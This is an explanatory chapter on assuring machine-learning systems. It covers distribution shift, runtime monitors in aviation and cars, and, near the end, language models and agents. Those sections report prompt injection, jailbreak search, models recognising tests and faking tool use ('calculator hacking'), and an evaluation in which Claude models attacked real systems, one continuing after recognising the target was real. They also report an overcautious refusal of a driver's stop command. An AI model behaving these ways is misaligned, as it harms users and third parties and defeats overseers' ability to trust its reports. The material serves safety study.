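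Exchangeability fails if the new image comes from a different source. Suppose the ranges contain the true distance for 90.5 per cent of daytime images but only 40 per cent of images from rainy nights. If rainy nights make up 1 per cent of the images, as in the company's test set, the average is 90 per cent, as promised. If they make up 20 per cent, the average falls to about 80 per cent, and nothing in the network's output reveals the change. Consecutive video frames aren't exchangeable either, because frames with large errors usually occur next to each other.

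If developers know the new mix, they can weight the 999 images to restore the guarantee, but only about ten are from rainy nights, so the effective sample is small. The 90 per cent is also an average over many images, as the daytime and rainy-night figures show, so a passenger on a rainy night has no reason to expect it, even if the company has calibrated the system perfectly for its usual mix.

### Claims that hold for more than one mix

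A company can make a stratified claim, which gives a separate error rate for each condition and leaves each operator to weight the rates by how often it meets those conditions. Operators in a desert and a rainy city can then use the same test results, and an operator whose weather or traffic changes only needs to recalculate its overall rate.

Testing each condition separately requires far more data, however. If Pai's sign detector had to meet its requirement in each of 20 conditions, with 99.9 per cent confidence that all 20 measurements were within the margin, developers would need about 36,800 independent images per condition, or 736,000 in total. They would need 26,400 to measure a single average.

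Developers can also use the worst group's error rate as their claim, since no mix of groups can have a higher average. For the robotaxis this would be 10 per cent, whatever the weather. The claim still holds under drift and feedback as long as they change only the proportions of the groups and not what each group contains. But it is 3.6 times the actual error rate in service, and because the estimate comes from only 100 images, a cautious assessor would use the upper limit of 18 per cent.

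It also gives the company an incentive to choose groups that hide high error rates. If it combined the 100 rainy-night images with 900 from dry nights, on which the network errs 1 per cent of the time, the combined error rate would be only 1.9 per cent. The cars would be no safer, so assessors need to agree on the groups before they see the results.

Developers can also take a middle course between a single distribution and the worst case by specifying a set of plausible distributions and claiming the highest error rate within it. For example, the company could claim an error rate of no more than 3.7 per cent as long as rainy nights make up at most 30 per cent of its driving. The economist Frank Knight distinguished decisions under risk, where people know the probabilities, from decisions under uncertainty, where they know only the possible outcomes. According to *Addressing uncertainty in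 the safety assurance of machine-learning*, safety assurance should aim for decisions under risk wherever certainty is impossible, and probability theory applies only given a plausible distribution or set of distributions. A range for the share of rainy nights is easier to defend than an exact figure, and weather records and booking data can support it.

If the company uses a set, somebody has to justify its limits. If they are too narrow, the claim may be false by December, and if they are very wide, it is no better than the worst-group claim. With a stated limit, the company can track the share of rainy nights and keep its cars off the road on further ones when that share approaches 30 per cent. The company has no error rate for snow and can't get one by changing the proportions of daytime and rainy nights, so it has to exclude snow from the ODD or collect enough images of it to make a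 third group.

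## Detecting at run time that a network has left its envelope

A car whose ODD excludes snow still needs a way to detect when snow starts to fall. It can do this with a runtime monitor, a component that watches a system in operation and triggers a safe response. Aviation has long used such monitors, and they work well there because instruments measure the quantities that define the flight envelope.

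### Aircraft that stay inside their limits

On many modern airliners, the pilot's stick sends a request to a computer, which moves the control surfaces and can therefore limit the request. In its *Special Conditions* (2024) for the Airbus A321neo XLR, the FAA describes a function that keeps the angle of attack below the value at which the wing would stall. If the pilot pulls the stick all the way back, the aircraft settles at the largest permitted angle. Another function, alpha-floor, increases engine thrust when the angle passes a set value.

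The FAA requires Airbus to show that no manoeuvre by the pilot can stall the aircraft. Test pilots slow it down with the stick fully back, in straight flight and in banked turns, with and without ice on the wings. An aircraft that meets this requirement needs no stall warning in normal operation, but Airbus must provide one for any failure of the stall protection unless it can show that the failure is extremely improbable.

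Protection also restricts the pilot. On conventional aircraft, pilots can exceed the structural limit in much of the flight envelope, and some have come to rely on that extra capacity in emergencies such as avoiding a collision. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2014) for the Airbus A350-900 therefore require the load-factor limiter to leave at least 2.5 g upwards and 1 g downwards available when the flaps and other high-lift devices are retracted. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2023), which cover the A321neo XLR's protections in general, also require that these functions not hinder recovery if the aircraft goes outside its limits.

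A monitor can also take full control from the pilot. In May 2016, a student F-16 pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at almost 9 g. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, 2021). The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) credits the system with saving 11 pilots and 10 aircraft between its introduction in 2014 and July 2020.

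### Acting while recovery is still possible

Auto GCAS is an example of runtime assurance, in which a simple, trusted controller takes over from a complex one that nobody can fully verify. On the F-16 the complex controller is the pilot, but it could equally be a neural network. *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), written by the standards body ASTM with drones in mind, describes the general design. An input manager checks the incoming data, and a safety monitor compares the aircraft's behaviour with a trigger threshold. If the behaviour crosses the threshold, a switch transfers control to a recovery function, and the monitor may return control later.

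Boeing's 777 uses a similar arrangement. According to *Certified Control* (2021), its main flight controller is complex and highly optimised, and a secondary controller based on the older 747's control laws keeps the aircraft within the envelope of that simpler design.

Developers must build the trusted parts to the level of assurance that the complex controller's task demands, as Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain in *ASTM F3269*, a paper on the standard's revision. The complex controller doesn't have to reach that level. Hobbs and colleagues add that developers can change the complex controller without verifying the safety mechanism again, which is a great advantage if the controller is a network they often retrain. But ASTM warns designers not to use the arrangement to make up for a poor complex controller.

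The hardest design decision is when to switch. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish between states that are allowed and states that are safe. A car two feet from a wall at 100 mph hasn't hit anything yet, so its state is allowed, but no brakes can save it. A state is safe only if the trusted controller can keep the vehicle in allowed states from then on. If A is the set of allowed states, the safe set S is a part of A that the vehicle never leaves under the trusted controller:

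if x(t₀) is in S, then x(t) is in S for all t ≥ t₀

The monitor must therefore switch before the vehicle leaves S, which may be long before it leaves A. Consider an aircraft in a 30-degree dive at 200 metres per second. If the recovery function needs 1.5 seconds to take over and level the wings, the aircraft loses 200 × sin 30° × 1.5 = 150 metres in that time. It then pulls up along an arc. With an acceleration of 4 g across its path, the radius of the arc is 200²/(4 × 9.81) ≈ 1,020 metres, and the aircraft loses another

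1,020 × (1 − cos 30°) ≈ 137 metres

The monitor has to act at least 287 metres above the ground, plus a margin for measurement error. In a 60-degree dive, the minimum is about 770 metres. A recovery function that pulled up more gently would need more height, so the monitor would have to interrupt the pilot earlier. A threshold that is too cautious causes false alarms, and ASTM tells designers to set an acceptable false-alarm rate and to prevent frequent switching back and forth.

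ASTM also limits where designers may rely on the arrangement. Every operating condition needs both a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that works there:

coverage = (conditions with a monitor) ∩ (conditions with a recovery function)

If monitors cover 90 per cent of a drone's operating conditions and recovery functions cover 95 per cent, between 85 and 90 per cent of the conditions have both. Nagarajan and colleagues write that developers must close the gaps with new monitors or recovery functions, or forbid the drone to operate in those conditions.

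### Why perception is different

An F-16's instruments measure its height and speed even when the pilot is unconscious, but a monitor for a pedestrian detector has no such independent measurement. If the network misses a pedestrian, its output shows an empty road, and the car's speed, position and steering all look normal. The monitor would have to find the pedestrian itself to establish that the output is wrong. That requires a better detector, which developers would use as the main detector if they had it.

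Runtime assurance also depends on trusted data, the only kind that ASTM allows the recovery function to accept. Developers can meet this requirement for a network that steers a drone, because other instruments measure the drone's position. But when a network locates the obstacles around a car, its output is the very information that the monitor and the recovery function need.

Additional sensors can expose some of a network's errors. If radar detects a large object in the lane and the camera network detects nothing, that is a good reason for the car to slow down. But radar can't detect whether a light is red or a painted arrow points left. For tasks like these, developers have to look for indirect signs that the network may be wrong.

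### Three kinds of monitor

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues sort these signs into three groups and match each with a type of monitor:

| Monitor | What it examines | Example for a runway detector | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODD | Measured operating conditions | Whether the aircraft is inside the approach cone | Errors in permitted conditions |
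| Out-of-distribution (OOD) | The input image | Whether the image is much brighter than the training images | Errors on familiar-looking images |
| Out-of-model-scope (OMS) | The network's activations or output | Whether the activations resemble those of earlier correct detections | Errors with ordinary-looking activations |

ODD monitors mostly check explicit rules, so developers can verify and certify them. A boundary fitted to recorded flights, like the affinity score for ACAS X, could serve as such a rule. OOD monitors usually learn statistics from the training data. Both kinds of monitor can reject an image before the network processes it, whereas an OMS monitor can run only after the network has done at least part of its calculation.

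Many detectors published under the OOD label examine the network's activations. Dario and colleagues class them as OMS monitors, because an unusual activation may come either from an unusual image or from the network's misreading of an ordinary one.

Valentin and colleagues use "out-of-model-scope" in a different sense for their runway network. They call an input out of scope if it fails to activate the content features, such as runway edges, on which the network has been shown to rely. Their monitor would discard the network's answer for such an input, even if the image looked valid and the answer was confident. Because the monitor checks only whether the expected features are activated, the network could still misplace a corner on an image that activates all of them.

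### Three monitors on one runway detector

Dario and colleagues tested one monitor of each type on a small object detector, YOLOv5-n. They trained the detector on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 others. They counted the detector as wrong on an image if it missed the runway or reported one that wasn't there. A detection counted as correct only if the overlap between the predicted and true boxes was at least 70 per cent of their combined area.

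The ODD monitor compared the aircraft's position and attitude with the approach cone, which allowed distances from 0.08 to 3 nautical miles and descent angles from 2.2 to 3.8 degrees. It read the position and attitude from the dataset's records, whereas a real aircraft would use its navigation sensors. The OOD monitor calculated the brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edge detail in each image, and rejected any image with an extreme value for any of these. For the OMS monitor, the researchers collected the network's final-layer values for correct detections in training, divided them into groups and drew a box around each group. The monitor rejected detections whose values fell outside all the boxes.

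The results below are percentages of all test images, except in the last column, which follows from the others:

| Monitors | Errors rejected | Errors accepted | Correct answers rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 19.6% |
| OOD | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.9% |
| OMS | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 18.1% |
| ODD and OMS | 7.4 | 12.7 | 20.3 | 17.6% |
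| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors rejected 48 per cent of the errors. Dario and colleagues take this as evidence that the three types complement each other, since the combined gain is close to the sum of the separate ones. But the monitors also rejected 41 per cent of all images, and rejecting that many at random would have removed about 41 per cent of the errors. Only 24 per cent of the rejected answers were wrong, compared with 20 per cent of all answers. Of the answers that got through, 17.7 per cent were wrong, only slightly less than without any monitor.

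The OMS monitor was the most selective: 38 per cent of the images it rejected were ones the network had got wrong. Adding the OOD monitor to the other two rejected many more correct answers without improving the error rate among accepted images. This comparison is slightly unfair to the ODD monitor, which is meant to keep the network from operating outside its specified conditions even where it is right. Dario and colleagues also chose a simple OOD monitor to illustrate the principle. Still, they conclude that monitors like these reject too many correct answers for use in a safety-critical system.

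In a further experiment, Dario and colleagues corrupted the test images with brightness changes, two kinds of blur, fog and noise, each at three strengths. The OOD monitor did much better at catching errors on these images. With the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 82 per cent of images. The OOD monitor rejected every image, while the OMS monitor caught about 6 per cent of the errors. They explain that an OMS monitor depends on the network's own calculations, so whatever disturbs the network can also disturb the monitor.

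At the strongest fog setting, the OOD monitor caught 96 per cent of the errors, but it did so by rejecting 95 per cent of all images, although the network was right on 71 per cent of them. With medium-strength frosted blur, it missed about 85 per cent of the errors, presumably because the blur barely changed the four properties the monitor measured.

### Novelty as a stand-in for error

Guérin and colleagues had earlier examined whether an unfamiliar input is a good sign of an error. They paired each of three sets of familiar images with nine kinds of unfamiliar ones, which gave 27 datasets, and ran two network architectures on all of them. Some unfamiliar images showed classes that the network didn't know. In others, the researchers had changed the brightness, blurred or pixelated the picture, or altered it to fool the network.

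They then simulated a perfect novelty detector by using the known labels. Such a detector works best on images of unknown classes, because every answer the network gives for them is wrong. Even with these images, it missed more than 7 per cent of the network's errors in most tests, because the network also made mistakes on familiar images. With altered images, it missed more errors and also rejected many correct answers.

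The share of errors that a novelty detector can catch depends on how many unfamiliar images the test contains. A classifier with an error rate of 6.3 per cent makes 630 errors on 10,000 familiar images. If the test also contains 10,000 images of unknown classes, a perfect novelty detector catches 10,000 of 10,630 errors, or 94 per cent. If it contains only 100, the detector catches 100 of 730, or 14 per cent. Unfamiliar inputs are usually rare in service, so a benchmark with equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images can make novelty detection look far more protective than it would be on the road.

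Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors and found that tests of novelty detection ranked them differently from tests of error detection. A box monitor, the type that Dario and colleagues later used, was clearly the best at catching errors but did not stand out in the novelty tests. When the researchers built its boxes only from training images that the network had classified correctly, it caught 77 per cent of errors instead of 75, with almost no additional false alarms.

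Later work has adopted the same standard. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set monitors' thresholds, defines a good monitor as one that rejects wrong predictions and accepts right ones, whether or not the input is familiar. Dario and colleagues also judge all their monitors by the network's errors, though their experiment isn't an independent replication, since Guérin and two of his earlier co-authors took part. Under heavy noise, the monitor that checked for novel inputs caught far more errors than the one that examined the network, even though novelty may be a poor measure of a monitor's value.

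Novelty detection can also be useful without predicting individual errors. Developers who have measured a 1 per cent error rate on familiar images can allow for those errors in the rest of the system. That measurement no longer applies when the images become unfamiliar, so an alarm is useful even if the network is right at that moment.

It is hard to prove that a detector will notice when a network has left its envelope. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (2022) points out that developers can measure a detector's false-alarm rate on familiar data but not its absolute detection rate, because nobody has a representative sample of everything outside the intended scope. This is consistent with proofs that detecting unfamiliar inputs in general requires further assumptions. The detection rate is easier to quantify for simple checks of known conditions.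 In the paper's example, half of all out-of-scope use happens because a car has left Germany, and the car detects this in 99 per cent of cases, so that check alone catches 0.5 × 0.99 = 49.5 per cent of out-of-scope use.

### Why most alarms are false

A monitor that detects 95 per cent of out-of-domain frames and raises a false alarm on only 5 per cent of normal ones sounds good. But if only 0.1 per cent of frames are out of domain, most of its alarms are false. Of 100,000 frames, 100 are out of domain and the monitor detects 95 of them. It also raises an alarm on 5 per cent of the other 99,900, which is 4,995 frames. The share of alarms that are right is

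95 / (95 + 4,995) ≈ 1.9%

At ten frames per second, the monitor would raise a false alarm about every two seconds. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5 per cent to about 0.095 per cent. Improving detection would hardly help, since even if the monitor caught all 100 out-of-envelope frames, only 2 per cent of its alarms would be correct.

An alarm that is usually false can still be worth acting on if a needless response does little harm. The alarm raises the probability that the car is out of domain from 0.1 to 1.9 per cent. There are about 53 false alarms for each correct one, so a response is worthwhile if the harm it prevents in a real case is more than 53 times the harm it does in a false alarm. Leaving a larger gap to the vehicle ahead might meet this condition, but an emergency stop on a motorway almost certainly wouldn't.

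Developers can reduce false alarms by combining frames, for example by having the car respond only if the monitor flags at least six of ten successive frames. If the flags were independent, a normal second of driving would trigger a response about three times in a million, while a second outside the domain would nearly always trigger one. If 0.1 per cent of seconds were outside the domain, more than 99 per cent of responses would be justified.

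But successive frames, like the images of taxiway signs, are rarely independent. Suppose that 3 per cent of normal seconds contain a harmless but unusual scene, such as a low sun, in which the monitor flags every frame, and that the remaining false alarms are scattered at random. The overall false-alarm rate is still 5 per cent, but the six-in-ten rule now triggers a response in every unusual scene, and only about 3 per cent of responses are justified. Developers therefore have to measure false alarms on continuous drives, not on shuffled images.

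Waiting for six frames also takes at least 0.6 seconds, during which a car at 20 metres per second travels 12 metres. The switching condition should include this delay, just as it should include the time an F-16 needs to level its wings. ASTM requires designers to account for the whole sequence, from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. A car could respond in stages, easing off the accelerator at the first flag and braking firmly only if the flags continue.

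### After the alarm

The system's next step depends on what it can do without the network. The helicopter weight estimator is a simple case because the crew can go back to the older, pessimistic calculation. An aircraft that loses its runway detector can break off the approach and climb away, which doesn't require a view of the runway. It can't keep doing this indefinitely, so if fog would trigger the monitor on every approach, the crew needs another way to land or enough fuel to reach another airport.

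Cars have a harder problem, because steering and braking safely nearly always require knowing what is around the car. If a driver needs ten seconds to put down a phone, look up and understand the situation, a car at 60 km/h travels 167 metres before the driver takes over. The network that set off the alarm may have to keep driving during those ten seconds. A remote assistant can also make mistakes, as Waymo's did with the school bus in Austin.

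If nobody is ready to take over, the car has to reach a minimal risk condition by itself. Developers can give the fallback its own simpler perception, such as a radar that detects only large objects ahead. They can also limit the car's speed so that it can always stop within the road it has already found to be clear. With the braking limits of Uber's test car, stopping from 20 metres per second takes 42 metres, or 54 with the delay for six flagged frames. If the car had found 60 metres of clear road before the alarm, it could stop within that distance, provided that it had interpreted the earlier images correctly and nobody stepped into the road.

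Stopping can itself be dangerous. A car that halts in a motorway lane at night may cause a rear-end collision, and one that halts on a level crossing or in front of an ambulance creates a new emergency. Whether a car should stop after an alarm therefore depends partly on how often the alarm is right. Suppose stopping in the lane carries a risk of 10 in 10,000, and driving slowly to the next lay-by carries a 1 in 100 risk of a collision when the network really is outside its envelope. If the alarm is right 3 per cent of the time, the added risk of driving on is 0.03 × 0.01, or 3 in 10,000, and the car should drive on. If it is right half the time, the added risk is 50 in 10,000, and the car should stop.

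The best response therefore depends on the place as well as the alarm. When several recovery functions are available, ASTM requires a scheme for choosing between them, and suggests picking the one with the lowest-risk outcome. A car might be programmed to stop in a lay-by if it can, otherwise on the hard shoulder, and in its own lane only if neither is available. In a long tunnel, the lane may be the only option, and the coverage rule for drones then applies to the car as well. Its developers have to build a fallback that works in tunnels or exclude tunnels from the ODD, even if the network performs well in them.

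## Language models and agents with open-ended inputs

A carmaker can exclude tunnels from an ODD because it decides what the driving function is for. People who use a language model decide that for themselves, and they can change their minds with every message. A language model is a neural network that reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of possible inputs 1,000 tokens long (about a page and a half) is

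100,000¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰

If everyone on Earth sent a different message every second for a century, they would try about 10¹⁹ of them.

An operating envelope is harder to define for a language model than for a camera-based pedestrian detector, which has one task and whose images developers can sort by conditions such as rain or glare. The message "delete the old ones" could refer to holiday photos or to a company's backups, depending on what the user wrote before. It is also harmless unless the model has a tool that deletes files. The number of possible inputs alone doesn't explain the difficulty, since there are vastly more possible one-megapixel images than prompts.

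An agent is a language model that uses such tools to act, sees the result and then chooses its next action. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) explains that a text-only model's errors are mostly misinformation, bias or inappropriate language, whereas an agent's output directly changes other systems. Developers describing an agent's operating conditions therefore have to include the conversation so far, the tools, and the current state of everything the tools can reach.

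### An operational design domain for AI

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023, for the security firm Trail of Bits) proposes an ODD for AI systems in general. She argues that a general-purpose model has too many applications for anyone to assess its risks without a defined operating envelope. Aviation regulators approve a particular aircraft design against specific requirements and have no procedure for approving a "generic" vehicle. Khlaaf therefore wants a separate risk assessment for each intended use of a model.

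Khlaaf starts, much as ISO 21448 does, from the idea that a system can meet its requirements and still hurt people, so someone has to look for the harm separately. AI developers often equate safety with value alignment, which means that a system's goals and behaviour match human values. Khlaaf treats value alignment as an ordinary system requirement.

The table below applies the five categories of her AI ODD to two invented products: a retailer's assistant that answers questions about parcels, and a general assistant that can browse the web, send emails and run code.

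| Category | Parcel assistant | General assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Application or domain | Deliveries for one retailer | Any field, from health to defence |
| Users and agents | Customers, and staff who take over difficult cases | Anyone with an account, and anyone whose emails or files it reads |
| Vector (where harm can enter or spread) | Chat box, order database | Chat box, web pages, emails, files, code |
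| Protected characteristics | Mainly language and disability | All of them |
| Assets | Parcels, addresses, refunds | Money, private correspondence, and whatever else the tools can reach |

The parcel assistant's ODD excludes medical advice, programming, other customers' orders and every tool except the order database. The general assistant's ODD excludes almost nothing, much like ISO's unlimited ODD for Level 5. Its developer can forbid certain purposes in the terms of use, but then has to rely on users to comply or on the system to detect violations.

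Khlaaf asks assessors to go through all the categories and consider the hazards that arise from their interaction. Her main lists contain 8 kinds of people, 6 vectors, 19 protected characteristics and 7 kinds of asset, or 6,384 combinations for a single application. Most will be irrelevant to parcels, so one team could get through them. Her 17 sample applications have more than 100,000 combinations in total, and even those applications are too broad for a general assistant. "Human health", for example, covers both reminding someone of an appointment and calculating a dose of insulin. Developers can't assess every intended use in advance if users are still finding new ones.

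One of Khlaaf's worked examples is a skin-cancer classifier whose training data underrepresent some groups. The trigger event is its use on non-white skin, and the effect is a higher risk of missed cancers. She rates the severity as "critical" and the frequency as "probable". The severity scale builds on *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (2022), which she wrote with four co-authors about OpenAI's code-writing model Codex. She considers that framework's list of hazard sources too general for finding hazards systematically, and intends the ODD categories to fix this. But she leaves a method for determining likelihood, which is half of the risk rating, to future research.

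The categories also describe the system's surroundings much better than its inputs. The parcel assistant's chat box accepts all 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ strings. A customer might write that her parcel contained tablets and ask how many to take. She is a permitted user and the chat box is a permitted interface, but the subject is excluded. The retailer needs software to recognise such messages, and that software will probably be another neural network that must handle any text a customer can type.

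### Spoken commands in a car

In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) at the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover examined the use of language models in cars. They point out that a carmaker usually buys a model that another company trained for general use. The carmaker must then vouch for the model in a particular vehicle without control over the training data, and often without access to the model's internal workings. These problems arise even though cars seem well suited to a narrow use, since carmakers have safety standards and a car can do only a short list of things.

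They tested Talk2Drive, an open-source system for controlling a car by voice. Whisper, a speech-recognition program, transcribes what the driver says. A language model then receives the transcript with a prompt about the current scenario and selects a script that operates the vehicle. The researchers spoke 30 commands into a laptop for each of four models, ten each for a highway, an intersection and a car park. They compared the selected scripts with those of a simple rule based on keywords:

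| Model | Mean delay | Longest delay | Distance covered at 20 m/s in the mean delay | Agreement with keyword rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 s | 4.6 s | 37 m | 17 of 30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 s | 4.5 s | 62 m | 21 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 s | 5.2 s | 73 m | 18 of 30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | about 19 s | 105 s | about 380 m | 19 of 30 |

The study focuses on two failure modes, delay and value misalignment. Even the fastest model takes too long for an urgent command, and a car using the slowest could travel two kilometres before responding. Feakins and colleagues conclude that models that reason step by step before answering are entirely unsuitable for cars. They base this broad conclusion on one such model and a second whose test they abandoned because the model was so slow. Delay also depends on the hardware and the connection, and a carmaker could run a smaller model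 inside the vehicle.

The clearest misalignment occurred when a driver at an intersection said "Stop here please" and GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it could not assist with that request. The other three models stopped. To prevent harm, developers train models to refuse some requests, but a refusal in a moving car can itself be hazardous.

The models also selected actions when Whisper had failed to transcribe the command correctly. In the test of Claude Opus 4.5, Whisper returned an empty transcript for "Slow down and move to the right lane", and the model selected a lane change to the left. In the test of GPT-5.2, Whisper turned an English sentence about leaving a car park into Welsh, and the model still chose the exit, which happened to be correct.

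The agreement figures don't show which model is best. With 30 commands, the uncertainty is about 17 percentage points either way, more than the difference between the highest and lowest scores. The keyword rule is also a poor standard of correctness, since it maps "Please speed up" to a lane change to the left. Feakins and colleagues use it only to compare the models, and they present the experiment as evidence that these failures can happen, not as an estimate of how often they do.

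Feakins and colleagues then try to write the safety argument that a carmaker would need. The top claim concerns a feature that a language model controls in a defined application, and it rests on showing that neither misalignment nor delay causes dangerously late steering. The carmaker has to address misalignment by justifying its choice of model, evaluation and guardrails, using ISO/PAS 8800. It has to address delay by justifying the computing hardware, the choice of model and the continuing tests, using ISO 21448. Feakins and colleagues mark several branches as incomplete. They found consistent errors in the evaluation and say it is unclear how a safety monitor would work. They covered only two causes of one hazardous event, so a complete argument would be far longer.

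### People who want the system to fail

ISO's exclusion of attacks and deliberate abuse is reasonable for a braking system, because few drivers tamper with their own brakes and carmakers have other standards for security. But users of a public chatbot try to get around its restrictions every day, out of curiosity, for fun, or because they want something it is supposed to withhold.

These users make a failure rate from random testing much less informative, because they search for inputs that cause failures. Suppose a forbidden request succeeds with one in 10,000 phrasings. An ordinary user would almost never come across one, but an attacker whose program tries 30,000 phrasings has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, and can then reuse and publish it.

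Agents are also open to an attack called prompt injection. For example, a user asks an agent to summarise her inbox, and one email contains an instruction to forward all invoices to a stranger. The model receives her request and the email in the same sequence of tokens, and it may follow the email's instruction. The sender has attacked the system, but the user has done nothing unusual. The same failure can occur without an attacker, as when a colleague's note ends with "delete this file after reading" and the agent deletes the file. As with the painted and worn road signs, the weakness is the same in both cases, but only the attack would fall outside ISO 21448.

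Khlaaf's approach handles this better than ISO's. She treats a threat as a possible type of hazard, and her "vector" category covers the routes an attacker could use, so one assessment can include both the email and the note. But she advises against borrowing security scoring schemes to measure the harm an AI system does, because they rank individual vulnerabilities and don't model the whole system. Assessors still have no stable attack rate for a risk calculation, since attackers change their methods when a developer blocks the old ones.

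### Tests that look like tests

Researchers write or select most safety test prompts to be difficult, so the results are weak evidence of how often a model will misbehave in service. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

OpenAI researchers have tried to solve both problems with real traffic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), they take conversations that users had with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message and have the new model write the next reply. Another model then checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about tools. The share of replies that it flags is a forecast of the new model's rate of misbehaviour after release, and the researchers can check this forecast later. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations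 from four releases.

When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation correctly predicted whether it rose or fell in 84 per cent of cases. In the categories where a comparison was possible, the simulation was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. Most of the predicted rates were within a factor of two to five of the actual rates.

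The method did less well when compared with simply assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, its forecasts were no better overall than that assumption, which had an advantage because many rates had barely changed. The worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2.

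To find the cause of such errors, they had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own later traffic, which removed any difference in what users wrote. The largest errors remained, so they came mainly from technical differences between the simulation and the real service. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. For these releases at least, the errors depended more on how accurately the simulation copied the service than on how recent the user messages were.

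Real traffic made a striking difference to test recognition. The researchers gave complete transcripts to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test:

| Source of the transcript | Share classified as a test |
|---|---|
| Conventional tests, in every category | 98.9 to 100% |
| Real use | 5.4% |

The copy relied mostly on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions. For the simulated conversations, this and two other measures of test awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real use. The fact that a model can recognise a test doesn't prove that it behaves differently in it. However, in conventional alignment tests, the model's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 1.2 to 26.8 per cent of samples, compared with 0.018 per cent in real use.

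When old conversations are replayed as a test, the new model could still recognise that it is being tested, because it continues a history that another model wrote. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a test in which researchers insert a record of bad behaviour into a model's context and observe whether the model continues it or admits to it. To pass consistently, a misaligned model would have to tell an inserted history from its own, an ability that could also let it recognise a replay.

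The method can't reliably detect rare disasters. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has less than a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. The sample also leaves out business customers and conversations with attached files, and old conversations can't show how people will use a new ability.

Agents are harder to replay because their actions depend on files and services that have since changed. If testers let an unreleased model act on live systems, the test could cause the harm it is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses for about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's employees used a coding agent. A judge that saw the real and simulated versions side by side mistook the simulated one for the real one in 11.6 per cent of cases. When the imitating model also had the original session, the code as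 it stood at the time, a database of earlier responses and read-only network access, this rose to 49.5 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

Outsiders have no access to private conversations, so *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts for recent models were within a factor of about three on average. But for six kinds of misbehaviour connected with agents, such as misreporting whether a task is finished, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. An independent auditor can therefore roughly predict a chatbot's behaviour from public chats, but has much less evidence about an agent's.

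### When the stated conditions are false

Developers can also be wrong about the conditions in which a system runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) described tests in which the company asked its Claude models to break into fictional targets and retrieve secret information. The prompts stated that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner that ran the environment.

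Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to three organisations. In one run, a model published a malicious software package, which 15 real computers downloaded and ran within about an hour.

The model's written reasoning shows why a model is a poor judge of its own operating conditions. Early on, the model wrote that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet was real. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026. Another model stopped when it worked out that its target was real. A third reached the same conclusion in four runs and continued each time. A car with a rainfall limit measures the rain instead of relying on the forecast. Similarly, a small program could have tried to reach an outside website before each run and cancelled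 the run if the connection succeeded.

The incident also complicates efforts to make tests more realistic. Testers want simulations that a model can't distinguish from real use, but a model that can't tell the two apart may also mistake real use for a simulation and treat real people's computers as part of the exercise.

### Restricting the use and the actions

The simplest way to handle open-ended inputs is to limit what the system can do. According to *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a 2024 guide from Anthropic advises developers to test first whether a single model call is enough. If a task needs several known steps, they can fix the order in advance. An autonomous agent is for tasks in which each step depends on what the previous one revealed. The retailer could go further and use the model only to sort each message into one of four types of request, which ordinary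 software then handles.

This makes Khlaaf's assessment feasible, but the chat box still accepts any text, and the model can put a message in the wrong group. If the assistant turns a question away, the customer may also take it to a general assistant that nobody has assessed for that use.

Developers can instead limit what the system may do, whatever it reads. *Agentic Problem Frames* (2026) argues that engineers should specify the agent's interaction with its environment, including a stage at which its actions are verified and approved. The advantage is easy to see with money. If ordinary software outside the model refuses any refund above £20 and stops after 500 refunds a day, then

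greatest daily loss from refunds = £20 × 500 = £10,000

This holds for all 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ messages, including every attack through the chat box. It covers the whole region, as the strength requirement for an airframe does. It is also a simple form of runtime assurance.

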